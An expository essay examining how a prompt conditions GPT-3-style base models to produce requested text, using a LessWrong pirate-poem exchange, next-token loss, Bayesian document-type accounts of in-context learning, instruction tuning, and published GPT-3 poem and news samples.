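# How a prompt makes a GPT-3-style language model write what was asked for

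## The pirate poem and what it is supposed to show

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues text, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. OpenAI trained it only to estimate what comes next in a given stretch of writing. Users soon found that when they typed a request for a recipe or a poem, the model often continued with the recipe or the poem. The training task did not treat requests differently from any other text, so it is not obvious why this should work. The usual explanation is that the request becomes part of the text to continue, and texts that open with a request tend to go on with the thing requested. Evidence is needed to establish how far this explanation holds, and for which models.

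The pirate example comes from *All of GG10's Comments + Replies*, a log of one user's posts on LessWrong. The forum hosts much of the public argument about how to get advanced AI to act as people want, a property its users call alignment. In the thread *Questions about the alignment problem*, GG10 asked why engineers could not scale up SayCan, a Google system in which a language model chooses steps for a robot, to human-level intelligence and tell it to "be aligned". Another user, Rafael Harth, answered that a language model's objective is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and that the most probable continuation of a text need not be friendly to humans, whatever the text asks for.

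GG10 disagreed, writing that if the prompt asks for a sequence of actions that leads to a lot of paperclips and is also aligned, the model will give high probability to an aligned plan, because the prompt specified one. Harth replied that this misdescribed the objective, which is only to predict the tokens most likely to follow a text that starts with those words. GG10 accepted that description but thought it changed little, since those tokens are "probably an aligned plan". As an example, GG10 said that when GPT-3 is told to write a poem about pirates, it writes a poem, but "it also makes sure that it is about pirates". The objective is still next-token prediction, GG10 wrote, but a user can condition the model to fulfil certain rules.

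Harth thought that this wording would win more agreement, but objected that it relied heavily on the word "probably". The two disagree less than it first appears. They agree about what the training objective is, and Harth did not dispute the poem. They differ over how much the opening words of a text determine the rest.

### From tokens to a poem

GPT-3 handles text as a string of tokens. For any string, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "Yo ho ho and a bottle of", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "rum".

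In training, the program compares these probabilities with the token that really did come next. The measure of error is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. If the model gave it a probability of one half, the surprise is 1 bit; if it gave it one in a thousand, about 10 bits. The training objective is the average surprise over the training text:

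$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a string of tokens into probabilities. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower $L$. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

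A language model's size affects what it can learn. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The smallest had 125 million parameters, and the largest, called GPT-3, had 175 billion. About 60% of the training mix was a filtered crawl of the web, and another 22% came from pages the team reached by following links. Two collections of books and the English Wikipedia made up the rest. A corpus like that will contain plenty of verse and plenty of text about pirates. It will also contain some pages where a request for a piece of writing is followed by the piece itself, and many where a request is followed by something else, such as a second request.

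The objective covers only this text. In *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective*, another LessWrong discussion, one participant concludes that GPT-3's task is to predict the next word of a random sample from its own dataset, with each part of the dataset weighted as it was in training. The participant accepts that, on this reading, there is no fact of the matter about what training signal GPT-3 would have received for a prompt outside the dataset. A new request for a pirate poem may well be such a prompt. If so, the formula above does not define a right answer to it, and what the model produces depends on how its training generalises. "It only predicts the next token" is therefore a weak premise for either side of the argument, because it describes how the weights were produced but leaves open what they do with new text.

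Using the model is a separate matter from training it. The user supplies a prompt, the text for the model to continue. The model outputs its probabilities for the next token, a small routine outside the network draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the routine adds that token to the end of the text. Then the whole thing runs again on the longer text. For GPT-3, prompt and continuation together have to fit in a window of 2,048 tokens, something like three pages. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ is the continuation, the chance of getting exactly that continuation, with no adjustment to the probabilities, is the product of the chances at each step:

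$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Conditioning means fixing $x$ and drawing $y$ from this distribution. A different request $x$ can change every factor in the product, but the weights $\theta$ stay as they were after training.

Users rarely draw from the raw probabilities. Temperature is a number that adjusts them, making likely tokens even likelier when it is below 1 and bringing the probabilities closer together when it is above 1. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, say 0.9, and draws only from that group.

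Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 every task through its prompt, without changing the model's weights, and classified the prompts by how many worked examples they contained. A few-shot prompt has several, typically between 10 and 100, a one-shot prompt has one, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. A bare request for a poem about pirates is zero-shot. The paper calls this the most challenging setting, and in some cases "unfairly hard", because an instruction alone can leave too much open. For example, even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash would be unsure which columns to include. The pirate request leaves at least as much open (a limerick or a ballad, Blackbeard or a children's party), but this makes it easier to satisfy, since almost any verse with a pirate in it will do.

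Two phrases in the forum exchange need to be more precise. Both writers talk about "the most likely tokens", and some methods do look for a likely continuation. For free-form answers to test questions, Brown and colleagues used beam search, which carries several candidate texts forward at once and favours the more probable ones. Ordinary sampling instead gives a spread of continuations, some of which may be off topic or not poems at all. The exact form of the pirate claim is that a large share of the continuations are poems about pirates. An experimenter can measure that share and replace Harth's "probably" with a number, which will vary with the prompt and the constraint.

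The other phrase, "makes sure", suggests a check, but no step in the loop compares the finished poem with the request and rejects it if it is off topic. The routine never changes a token once it has drawn it. If the poem stays about pirates for twenty lines, that is because at each step the model gave higher probabilities to words that fit, given the request and the lines so far.

### Three claims in one remark

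GG10's remark packs together three claims, and they need different kinds of support.

The claim about output is that people who ask for a pirate poem get one. GG10 quotes no poem, and a single good one would be weak evidence anyway. To support the claim, someone would need to decide what qualifies as a poem about pirates, then generate a batch of continuations from a named model at stated sampling settings and count all of them. The main danger is selection, because people post the samples they like. If a model met the request only one time in five, a user who kept trying until it succeeded would need five attempts on average, but would post only the successful one.

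Another claim is that conditioning on the prompt caused the poem to be about pirates. To test this, an experimenter can change the prompt while keeping the weights and sampling settings fixed. If "glaciers" replaces "pirates" in the prompt, the ships should disappear from the poem. That result would show that the prompt matters, but not which feature of it matters. The word "pirates" raises the chance of "ship" and "treasure" even without an instruction, because those words often appear together in ordinary writing. Alternatively, the words "write a poem about" may matter, by setting the form and marking the next noun as the topic. An experimenter can separate these explanations with a prompt that mentions pirates in passing and asks for a poem about something else. If the poem is still mostly about pirates, association explains more than the instruction does.

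For the argument with Harth, GG10 needed the claim that what works for "about pirates" also works for weightier constraints, up to and including "aligned". No number of pirate poems can establish this, because anyone can check a poem's topic by reading it, but whether a plan is good for people depends on what happens when somebody carries it out. The evidence would have to come from constraints of rising difficulty, and above all from cases where a text can seem to meet the constraint without meeting it.

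Some of these claims could be true and others false. The poem might reliably be about pirates mostly because of something other than the prompt, and the prompt might fully determine topics but have very little influence on values.

### Which GPT-3?

"GPT-3" has meant more than one kind of model, which complicates the claim about cause and isn't mentioned in the forum exchange. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that a family of models called InstructGPT had become the default on its API, the service through which outside users and programmers reach its models. Axios reported the change the same day in *An AI to follow instructions*. OpenAI made these instruction-tuned models by training GPT-3 further on people's demonstrations and rankings of answers, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes.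 Many users kept calling the new models GPT-3.

The two kinds of model can respond very differently to the same request. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave Axios the example of asking a model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The base model might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang because, Leike said, it is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth. This is a single example from a company promoting a new product, so it doesn't show how often the base model fails to do what was asked. It does show that a bare request works less reliably with a base model than GG10's remark implies.

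The timing suggests that GG10 had an instruction-tuned model in mind. The thread discusses SayCan, which Google made public in the spring of 2022, so the remark came after the change of default. By then, a user who typed a request into OpenAI's service would have got an instruction-tuned model unless they chose otherwise. The other sample in the thread is also consistent with this. GG10 asked GPT-3 for a plan, aligned with human values, to make as many pencils as possible, and it returned a single sentence that answered the request. A base model could have produced that sentence too, but it could as easily have produced a list of further assignments.

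So the pirate example probably describes an instruction-tuned model, but GG10 did not name a version, and anyone could still choose the base model instead of the default. GG10 may also have been describing a general impression of GPT-3, formed partly from samples people had posted in 2020, rather than any particular run.

If the bet is right, half of GG10's remark is wrong as stated. The objective was no longer "still only predicting the next token", because people's judgements of good answers had shaped the last stage of training. The prompt still conditions such a model in the sense defined above. But the model's tendency to fulfil requests may be due in good part to the added training, and a poem from that model cannot show how much of that tendency next-token prediction had already produced.

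OpenAI wrote that one way to think of the added training is that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but which were hard to draw out with prompts alone. Its reason was that the added training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, too little to teach the model much that was new. This argument is plausible. If it is right, a pirate poem from an instruction-tuned model is fair evidence that the base model could write pirate poems. But the poem does little to show that a plain request was enough to get one from the base model, which GG10's point depended on.

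The date of a published sample helps to show which kind of model wrote it, though not in every case. A sample from 2020 is almost certainly from a base model. One from 2021 most likely is too, but this is less certain because OpenAI put an early version of InstructGPT on its service that January. From the end of January 2022, a sample is presumed to come from InstructGPT, and anyone who wants to use a "GPT-3" poem as evidence about next-token prediction needs the name of the exact model. Even "InstructGPT" is a loose label. OpenAI noted that the versions on its service were updated ones, trained on the same human feedback but by a slightly different method from the one it had published.

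## Theory: why predicting text can amount to doing the task

OpenAI has suggested that the added training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. This assumes that next-token prediction can teach a network to write a poem on request. There is a fairly simple argument that it can, based on the training loss and the fact that some pages in the corpus open with a title or a request and continue with text that fits the opening.

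### What the loss favours

The training loss is the average surprise per token, and the surprise at each token depends on all the text before it, including the title. Suppose a poem has "pirates" in its title and "ship" in its third line. With invented numbers, a model that ignores the title might give "ship" a probability of 0.0001, which is 13.3 bits of surprise. If using the title raises the probability to 0.01, the surprise falls to 6.6 bits, a reduction of log₂(100), which is also about 6.6 bits. Training consists of finding reductions of this kind, in very small steps.

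The probabilities at each position must add up to one, so the extra probability for "ship" has to come from other words. In this example, that raises the loss by about 0.014 bits at every position where another word appears. The adjustment lowers the average loss if "ship" appears more than about once in 460 positions, which is plausible in a pirate poem and very unlikely on a page about the Pittsburgh Pirates, a baseball team. A model whose probabilities depend on "pirates" and "poem" together can therefore reach a lower loss than one that responds to "pirates" alone. It can also lower its loss on line breaks and rhymes.

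A model learns from its training corpus to follow the title "The Pirates" with a poem about pirates, even though the loss has no term for poems, pirates or requests. People who give a poem that title mostly go on to write about pirates, and the model can't predict their writing well without giving high probability to the words they chose.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, turn this into a general claim. They take the average loss at each position in the text, $c_\ell$, and compare it with $h_\ell$, the uncertainty about token $\ell$ that would remain for someone who knew the true statistics of the training text and had read everything before that token. Then

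$$c_\ell \ge h_\ell \quad \text{at every position } \ell,$$

and the two are equal only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. If the text has the same statistics wherever the window starts, $h_\ell$ can fall or stay level as $\ell$ grows, but it can't rise. A model that reaches the minimum loss must therefore, on average, predict at least as well late in a passage as early in it, and better wherever the earlier text is informative. Riechers and colleagues call this improvement in-context learning and describe it as a mathematically inevitable result of succeeding at next-token prediction.

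One of their experiments shows this effect on a small scale. They generated sequences of filler words with an occasional "Mr." followed by a name, which was always Dursley in half of the sequences and always Wonka in the other half. They then trained a small transformer, the kind of network GPT-3 is, to predict the next token. The trained model was uncertain about the first name in a sequence, which could be either one, but highly confident about every later name. A recurrent network, an older design without the transformer's attention mechanism, learned the same thing. Neither network was given a rule about keeping names consistent. They learned to do so because the names were consistent in the training sequences, and predicting those sequences well required it.

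The proof covers prompts drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and "learning" in it means only that the loss falls. It doesn't establish that any particular request will succeed. To predict that, one has to consider what usually follows the request in the training text.

### What kind of page is this?

A line such as "Write a poem about pirates" could sit at the top of several kinds of page. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a continuation and $z$ the document type, which the model never sees directly. The rules of probability give

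$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z, x)$$

The probability of a continuation is the sum of its probabilities under each type of document the prompt could have come from, weighted by how likely that type is given the prompt. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like the document type $z$ a latent variable. By Bayes' rule, the weight $p(z \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$, which is how often that type of document contains the prompt $x$ times how common the type is. A predictor that matched the training text perfectly would give the same probabilities as this sum, even if nothing inside it corresponded to a document type.

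Here is an example with invented numbers. After the bare request, suppose the page is a request with its poem with probability 0.3, a list of writing exercises with probability 0.5, and a forum thread with probability 0.2. The first kind of page almost always continues with a pirate poem, and the other two seldom do:

$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.315$$

Fewer than a third of the continuations would be pirate poems. If the user then adds a second line, "Poem:", the weights shift a good deal toward the setting where somebody is about to fulfil the request, because that line is common there and rare in the other two settings.

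| Document type (all numbers invented) | Weight after the request | Chance that "Poem:" comes next | Weight after "Poem:" | Chance of a pirate poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request followed by its poem | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| List of writing exercises | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Forum thread | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

We get the new weights by multiplying each old weight by the chance of the added line, which gives 0.18, 0.01 and 0.01, and dividing each result by their total, 0.20. The chance of a pirate poem rises to about 0.86. We simplified by holding the last column fixed, though a forum thread in which someone has just typed "Poem:" is more likely than most threads to contain a poem.

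The word "Poem:" works without adding an instruction because exercise lists rarely contain it, which makes it 30 times more probable on a page with a poem than on a list. On this account, a prompt is evidence about where a text came from, and what the user wants matters only so far as the prompt resembles text in which someone with that wish got it. GG10 and Harth missed this point in their disagreement. The most likely tokens after a request are "probably" what it asked for only when pages containing the requested text are more likely sources of the prompt than exercise lists are.

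The same arithmetic applies during generation, because each token the model draws becomes part of the text it conditions on. Suppose that after the bare request the model draws "2.", as if a second exercise were coming, and that this token has a probability of 0.4 in an exercise list, 0.001 on a page with a poem and 0.01 in a thread. The weight on the exercise list rises from 0.5 to about 0.99, and the chance of a pirate poem drops to roughly 0.02. A base model therefore tends to continue the kind of page it has started, whether that is an exercise list or the requested poem about pirates.

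### A setting where the idea can be proved

The document-type explanation is hard to test on GPT-3 because nobody can list the document types in a web crawl. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) built an artificial corpus in which the types are known. To make each document, they first pick a "concept", which serves as its type. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens. A language model trained on these documents can predict well only if its probabilities reflect which concept produced the current document.

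The paper's prompts are few-shot. Its illustration has lines saying that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the continuation. Biographies in the training text might go from name to nationality to occupation, but they don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The prompt as a whole is therefore improbable text, even though each line is ordinary. The question is whether a predictor trained on normal documents can still pick out the right concept.

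Xie and colleagues prove that predicting text can amount to doing the task, under several assumptions. The model must fit the training distribution exactly, and the concept behind the prompt must be in the training mix. The separator between examples must not point strongly to a wrong concept, and each example must start roughly the way text starts after a separator. The prompt must also be possible under the right concept.

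The theorem compares two quantities for each rival concept: the average evidence that one example provides for the right concept over the rival, summed over the example's tokens, and the error that the awkward joins between examples can introduce. If the evidence is larger than the error for every rival, the weight on each rival shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and in the limit the model's top answer is the best possible one. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins. When two concepts are too similar to tell apart, confusing them does little harm because they give similar answers. A second result shows that, given some smoothness conditions, the remaining error in this case shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the length of an example.

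The researchers ran their experiments on a dataset they named GINC, which contained about 10 million tokens in 1,000 documents generated from five concepts. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and tested them with prompts of 0 to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts. It did not rise when the training data came from a single concept, or when the data contained every possible token transition in random order. The models therefore needed varied training text in which each document followed one concept from beginning to end.

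Reordering the four examples in a prompt changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, although order shouldn't matter much if the examples are independent evidence about one concept. In some settings, a prompt with no examples did better than one with a few. The proposed explanation is that the unnatural format interferes with the model's predictions until there are enough examples to make up for it.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the pirate request. Its guarantee holds as the number of worked examples grows, and the request contains none. The theorem also concerns only the most probable next token, while a poem is a few hundred tokens drawn at random. But the same mechanism applies. A prompt can be improbable as a whole and still shift nearly all the weight to the right type, provided that the type exists in the training text and the prompt contains enough evidence for it.

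### Why the obvious prompt may not be the best

If a prompt is evidence about where a text came from, the best prompt is the evidence that best separates the wanted source from other possible sources, and it may not resemble what the user wants. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) studies this using sequences of zeros and ones, which are simple enough for a computer to try every possible prompt. It scores each prompt by the average surprise that the model, given that prompt, assigns to sequences from the target task, and the best prompt has the lowest score.

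In the paper's simplest case, half the training sequences come from a coin that gives a one 20% of the time and half from a coin that gives a one 70% of the time. The task is to make the model behave like the 70% coin. The best prompt is all ones, rather than the more natural choice of a typical run from that coin, with about seven ones in ten. By the paper's formula for the weights, an ideal predictor still gives the 20% coin a weight of about 1.7% after four ones and a zero, but only about 0.2% after five ones. Zeros are a normal part of the 70% coin's runs, but the 20% coin produces them more often, so each zero counts as evidence for the wrong coin. The model won't continue the prompt with all ones, because neither coin in its training produced only ones.

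The best prompt depends on the training mix. When Wenliang and colleagues trained a model on coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best prompt for a 70% coin contained about 70% ones, once the prompt and the sequences were long enough. When the training mix favoured some biases over others, the best proportion shifted again. They also tried to get a model trained on the two coins to imitate a 60% coin, which was not in its training data, and the share of ones in the best prompt had no visible relation to 60%. Users of GPT-3 know their task but not the training data, so they can't work out the best prompt from the task alone.

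They then tested a game closer to practical prompting, in which the player chooses between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. The training data recorded players of every skill level, from random to expert. Each prompt consisted of eight moves with their rewards, and the model then played 300 moves on new machines. Prompts recorded from an expert did worse than the best prompts found by exhaustive search, which showed little exploration and kept to the machine that paid. They even did worse than a handwritten prompt with no exploration. The best prompts got the same return as the expert demonstrations at a quarter of the length. On the evidence account, a likely reason is that an expert's early exploration looks much like a beginner's play, though the details depend on how the team built its mixture of players.

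The effect is small in the two-coin case, where the natural prompt does almost as well as the best one. After four ones and a zero, the chance of another one is 0.69, against a target of 0.7. Many prompts had almost the same score, so searching for the best one on a limited sample often turned up a different winner each time. Wenliang and colleagues saw the same instability with real language models. They trained GPT-2 and Gemma-3 further on film reviews, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many candidate prompts, and measured how well each prompt helped the models predict positive or negative reviews. The search seldom found the best prompt with 250 reviews to score against, and it needed about 1,700 to find it half the time. The winning prompts tended to be very short, and their sentiment did not always match that of the reviews.

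Riechers and colleagues found a related effect when they trained networks on coins with many different biases and then showed them a fair one. The networks' predictions got worse at first and recovered later, because the first few flips of any coin look lopsided and shifted the predictions towards a biased coin. More context lowers the loss on average over the training mix, but can temporarily raise it for a particular source. They also show that the loss on one source depends on which other sources were in training. How well a base model responds to a request for a pirate poem may therefore depend on what else on the web opens with similar words, however plainly the user phrases the request.

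### How nearly real models match the ideal

The predictors discussed so far have been ideal, or small networks close to ideal. Good evidence suggests that networks can come close when researchers design the data. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) summarises earlier work in which large enough transformers matched the best possible predictor on mixtures of synthetic tasks, while smaller ones seemed only to approximate it. These results may not hold for commercial models trained on the web.

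Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested several of them. They looked at data where order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. For such data, a predictor that follows Bayes' rule has to pass a consistency check, the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n)$$

The probability of heads on the next flip must equal the probability of heads $k$ flips from now. To estimate the second probability, the tester has the model generate the intervening flips many times and averages the resulting predictions. The generated flips contain no information about the real coin, so on average they should not change the prediction. If the prediction drifts, the model is in effect using its own output as evidence about the coin.

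After 50 real flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. They failed more often when they generated 100 more. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on made-up medical cases written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that the experiments falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) builds on that result and warns social scientists of an "illusion of probabilism", in which a model's varied answers can look like a coherent set of beliefs without being one.

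The largest GPT-3 model was one of the two models that followed the rule most closely on coin flips, and it did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain the difference. If they are right, the document-type account fits base models better than the models most people now use, as one would expect of a theory about next-token prediction.

Falck and colleagues also explain how small faults can add up. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token. The chance of at least one error is then 22% over 25 tokens and 63% over 100. For this reason, they limited most of their tests to short continuations. A pirate poem can easily run past 100 tokens, although a single odd word rarely spoils it.

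Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that no current model is an exact Bayesian predictor. Transformers read their examples in sequence, and shuffling them often changes the answer. But training penalised models for giving the actual next token a low probability, not for order sensitivity as such. Chlon and colleagues therefore ask how many more bits a model needs to encode the text than the ideal predictor would. They prove that the average excess from using one arbitrary order equals the excess that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over all the orders, plus an extra amount due to not averaging. This extra amount comes from order sensitivity, and an experimenter can measure it.

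The excess loss was small on simple sequences. After 256 symbols, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, had an excess loss of 0.020 bits per prediction on coin flips and 0.039 bits on sequences drawn from four symbols. For the 14-billion version, the figures were 0.011 and 0.022. A fair coin flip carries one bit, so these are errors of a few per cent at most. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to plain counting of past symbols, especially when there were few examples to count. On a harder task, continuing pairs of numbers related by a noisy straight line, the excess was 0.131 bits after 100 pairs, and 0.318 bits with a second input variable.

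The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Falck and colleagues refute the claim that these models carry out Bayes' rule exactly, and Chlon and colleagues show that on some easy tasks, departing from the rule makes predictions only slightly worse. The second finding matters more for the pirate poem, since a small error in the weights only slightly changes the share of on-topic poems. But a small effect on digits doesn't establish a small effect on requests in English, and the Qwen models in these tests were mostly instruction-tuned. The martingale test also doesn't apply to poems, because the order of the lines is part of the text.

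The pirate example also requires a different kind of inference from estimating the bias of a coin. The model has to use evidence about what kind of source produced the text, not just about the settings of a known kind of source. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) points out that earlier work left open whether transformers select among competing classes of hypothesis, and whether their inference is Bayesian quantitatively as well as qualitatively. It proposes tasks where the exact weights on the hypotheses can be computed, so that researchers can measure how closely a network matches them. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) likewise uses the Bayesian predictor as a standard for networks, without assuming that a trained network meets it. It seems right to treat the document-type formula the same way for GPT-3. The formula describes the target that training pushed the model towards,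 but how close the model came is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from prompt to prompt.

### Prompts that training never covered

The hardest case for the theory is a prompt unlike anything in the training text. The loss is an average over the corpus, so a rare opening contributes almost nothing to it. If GPT-3's predictions were 5 bits worse than the ideal at 30 of its 300 billion training positions, its average loss would rise by 0.0000000005 bits per token, too little to notice. A model can therefore have a very low loss and still predict poorly after unusual prompts. If a prompt has no counterpart in the corpus, the loss doesn't directly limit the error.

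The LessWrong discussion of GPT-3's objective, mentioned earlier, was partly about how to describe this case. The participant who opened it considered both a narrow reading, which ties the objective to GPT-3's own dataset, and a broader one, on which the task is to predict the next word of typical internet text from 2019. On the broader reading, the correct answer to a new request for a pirate poem would in principle be the distribution of continuations that such a request would have had on the web that year. The participant worried that the narrow reading makes it impossible by definition for a model to do well in training and badly on new prompts, since that reading sets no standard for new prompts.

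The reply was that this does no harm, because one can still ask what training signal GPT-3 would have received if the prompt had been in the data. This is of limited help, because the signal depends on the next token, and a text that nobody wrote has no next token until someone supplies one. A supporter of GG10 would supply a good poem, while a sceptic would supply a second exercise. Another participant argued that GPT-3 does minimise its prediction loss, but that one may also describe it as following a goal such as "write coherent text", so long as one can explain how the training data led to that behaviour. This is reasonable, but one then has to explain why the behaviour should extend to the new prompt.

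The GINC experiments give some idea of when it does. All the few-shot prompts were improbable as training text, yet the models handled them if the underlying concept was familiar. In-context learning failed when Xie and colleagues built prompts from five concepts that had not been in training. The type of network also mattered. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer reached a loss of 1.33 on held-out text and 81% accuracy on prompts with 64 examples, while an LSTM had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but 96% accuracy. Both were trained on the same objective and did almost equally well on it, but their accuracy differed widely on prompts that the objective barely covered.

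Xie and colleagues suggest that a model that learns content and form separately might be able to combine a familiar content with a familiar form, even if the pair never occurred in training. They did not test this. Writing a pirate poem requires little such combining, since the web surely has some already. Writing one in the form of a tax return would require more. Neither the theorem nor the loss formula covers a request if neither the full response nor its parts appear in the training text, and Riechers and colleagues leave prompts from outside the training distribution to future work.

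## Published samples from the original GPT-3

The theory gives reasons to expect that a base model will sometimes write a pirate poem, but it doesn't predict how often. Samples that people published in 2020 are useful to examine because their date means they almost certainly came from the base model, and several are similar to the pirate poem.

### Four poems called "Shadows on the Way"

Brown and colleagues got GPT-3 to write poems without an explicit instruction by giving it a prompt laid out like a page from an anthology. The prompt included the titles, poets' names and text of "The City" by C. P. Cavafy, with its translator's name, and "Some Trees" by John Ashbery. It ended with a new title, "Shadows on the Way", and the name of the American poet Wallace Stevens, at the point where an anthology would print the poem.

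The team tried a few prompts, then drew four samples from this prompt at temperature 1, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. They printed all four. Each sample is verse, but they follow the title in different ways.

| Opening of the poem | Lines | Use of the title |
|---|---|---|
| A walker needs shadows on the way | 15 | The whole phrase is in the first line |
| "There is a way in the world" | 36 | The whole phrase is in line 29 and again in the last line |
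| "The sun was all we had" | 25 | "Shade" twice and "shadowed" once; footsteps and a stairway, but no road |
| "Nobody will come to this place" | 19 | Neither "shadow" nor "way"; an empty road and a rising darkness |

The last poem doesn't contain the word "shadow", but most readers would still count it as a success. The poem that opens with the sun is doubtful because it is mostly about memory and white fields, so a lenient judge would count four successes and a strict one three. The 36-line poem is good evidence that the title can have a lasting effect, because the phrase returns after 28 lines without it. That poem also moves from a small town to a wood, so the example poems "The City" and "Some Trees" may have influenced its subject as well as its form. The paper doesn't test whether the poems sound like Stevens.

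The team cut each output off where the model began a new title and author or switched to prose commentary. The document-type account explains why they had to: another title usually follows a poem in an anthology, and a critic's remarks might follow one on a page for students. The prompt didn't ask for a single poem, so the text wouldn't naturally stop when the poem ended. Cutting there makes the samples look more like answers to a request than the raw output did. It could also hide failures, because a continuation that turned to commentary after two lines would appear in print as a two-line poem. All four of these samples are much longer than that.

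Four successes out of four is encouraging, but the usual 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 40% to 100%. The team tried other prompts first, which doesn't bias this estimate if they drew four new samples after choosing the prompt, as the paper's wording suggests. The estimate applies only to that prompt, which they presumably chose because it worked well. The paper doesn't describe how the other prompts did or whether a plain "write a poem" was among them.

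### A plain request for a sunset poem

David Wilson's *Conversations with an AI* (2020), a series of blog posts, contains the published case closest to GG10's example. Wilson got access to GPT-3 two weeks before he began the series, and he tried poetry because he liked a Stanisław Lem story about a machine that writes verse.

Wilson reported on 5 October that his first prompt, "Write a poem about a sunset", produced twelve short lines of grumbling. The speaker wonders what kind of sunset, admits to not knowing how to write a poem, and thinks of writing one about how to write a poem instead. Wilson then asked politely, with "Please would you write a poem about a sunset", and GPT-3 returned two hesitant lines of introduction, the title "Sunset", and two lines about the sun going to sleep and an orange sky fading. When he sent the polite prompt again, GPT-3 began with a remark about how little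 it takes to get poets to write poems, then continued in prose about a TED talk and somebody called Meyer.

Only one of the three attempts produced a sunset poem, and it was very short. The grumble could arguably count too, since it has the line breaks of a poem and mentions a sunset. Wilson doubted that "please" had made any difference, since GPT-3 rarely gave the same output twice. He was right to doubt it, because one run of the blunt request and two of the polite one are too few to separate the effect of a word from chance. Even when pooled, one success in three runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

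Wilson suggested thinking of a prompt as the question "What does this remind you of?" rather than as a command. He offered this as an intuition, not as an account of how the model works, but it is close to the idea that the model infers a document type. A blunt instruction to write a poem could come from a homework sheet, where a reluctant pupil's reply could plausibly come next. Similarly, the request in OpenAI's published Moon-landing sample could come from a list of such requests, and the base model followed it with four similar ones.

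The samples alone are weak evidence that the anthology page worked better than the request, although the theory predicts that it would, and OpenAI later wrote that GPT-3 "can be coaxed" to perform tasks with carefully engineered prompts. The two tests produced five successes in seven outputs, counting the Stevens poems leniently and the sunsets strictly. If the prompt made no difference, all four anthology outputs would still be among the five successes one time in seven. The tests also used poems on different subjects, and Wilson's post doesn't give his sampling settings.

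### An opening sentence that became a tweet

Brown and colleagues had a similar problem with news articles. Earlier researchers had generated articles by giving GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, a plausible first sentence for a news story. When the team tried this with GPT-3, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and continued with replies or follow-up tweets. They attributed this to GPT-3's training data, which had a much smaller share of news than GPT-2's. The result fits the document-type account, since a sentence of news could begin either an article or a tweet.

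Brown and colleagues solved this by putting three news articles in the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of the article they wanted. A Twitter thread hardly ever contains three full articles, so on the document-type account this shifts nearly all the probability to news. They report that the model could then "reliably" generate short articles, but they don't give a failure rate. The new prompt also supplied a title and subtitle where the old one had a first sentence, and some of the improvement may have come from that change.

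Writing a news article is easier for a language model than keeping the article consistent with its headline. One of the published samples is titled "United Methodists Agree to Historic Split", with a subtitle saying that people who oppose gay marriage will form their own denomination. The article first describes the new denomination as conservative, which fits the subtitle. It then contradicts the subtitle by reporting a vote for stricter rules against gay clergy and same-sex weddings and saying that the people who opposed those rules plan to leave. Even so, in the team's experiment on telling machine-written news from human-written news, readers found this article the hardest to identify, with an accuracy of 12%.

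Another sample is about the actor Joaquin Phoenix. According to the title and subtitle, he had made a promise about his tuxedo and would not change for each awards event, presumably meaning he would wear the same one. In GPT-3's article, he instead promises not to change himself to fit Hollywood. Both articles are about the right people and events, so both would pass a check of the topic alone.

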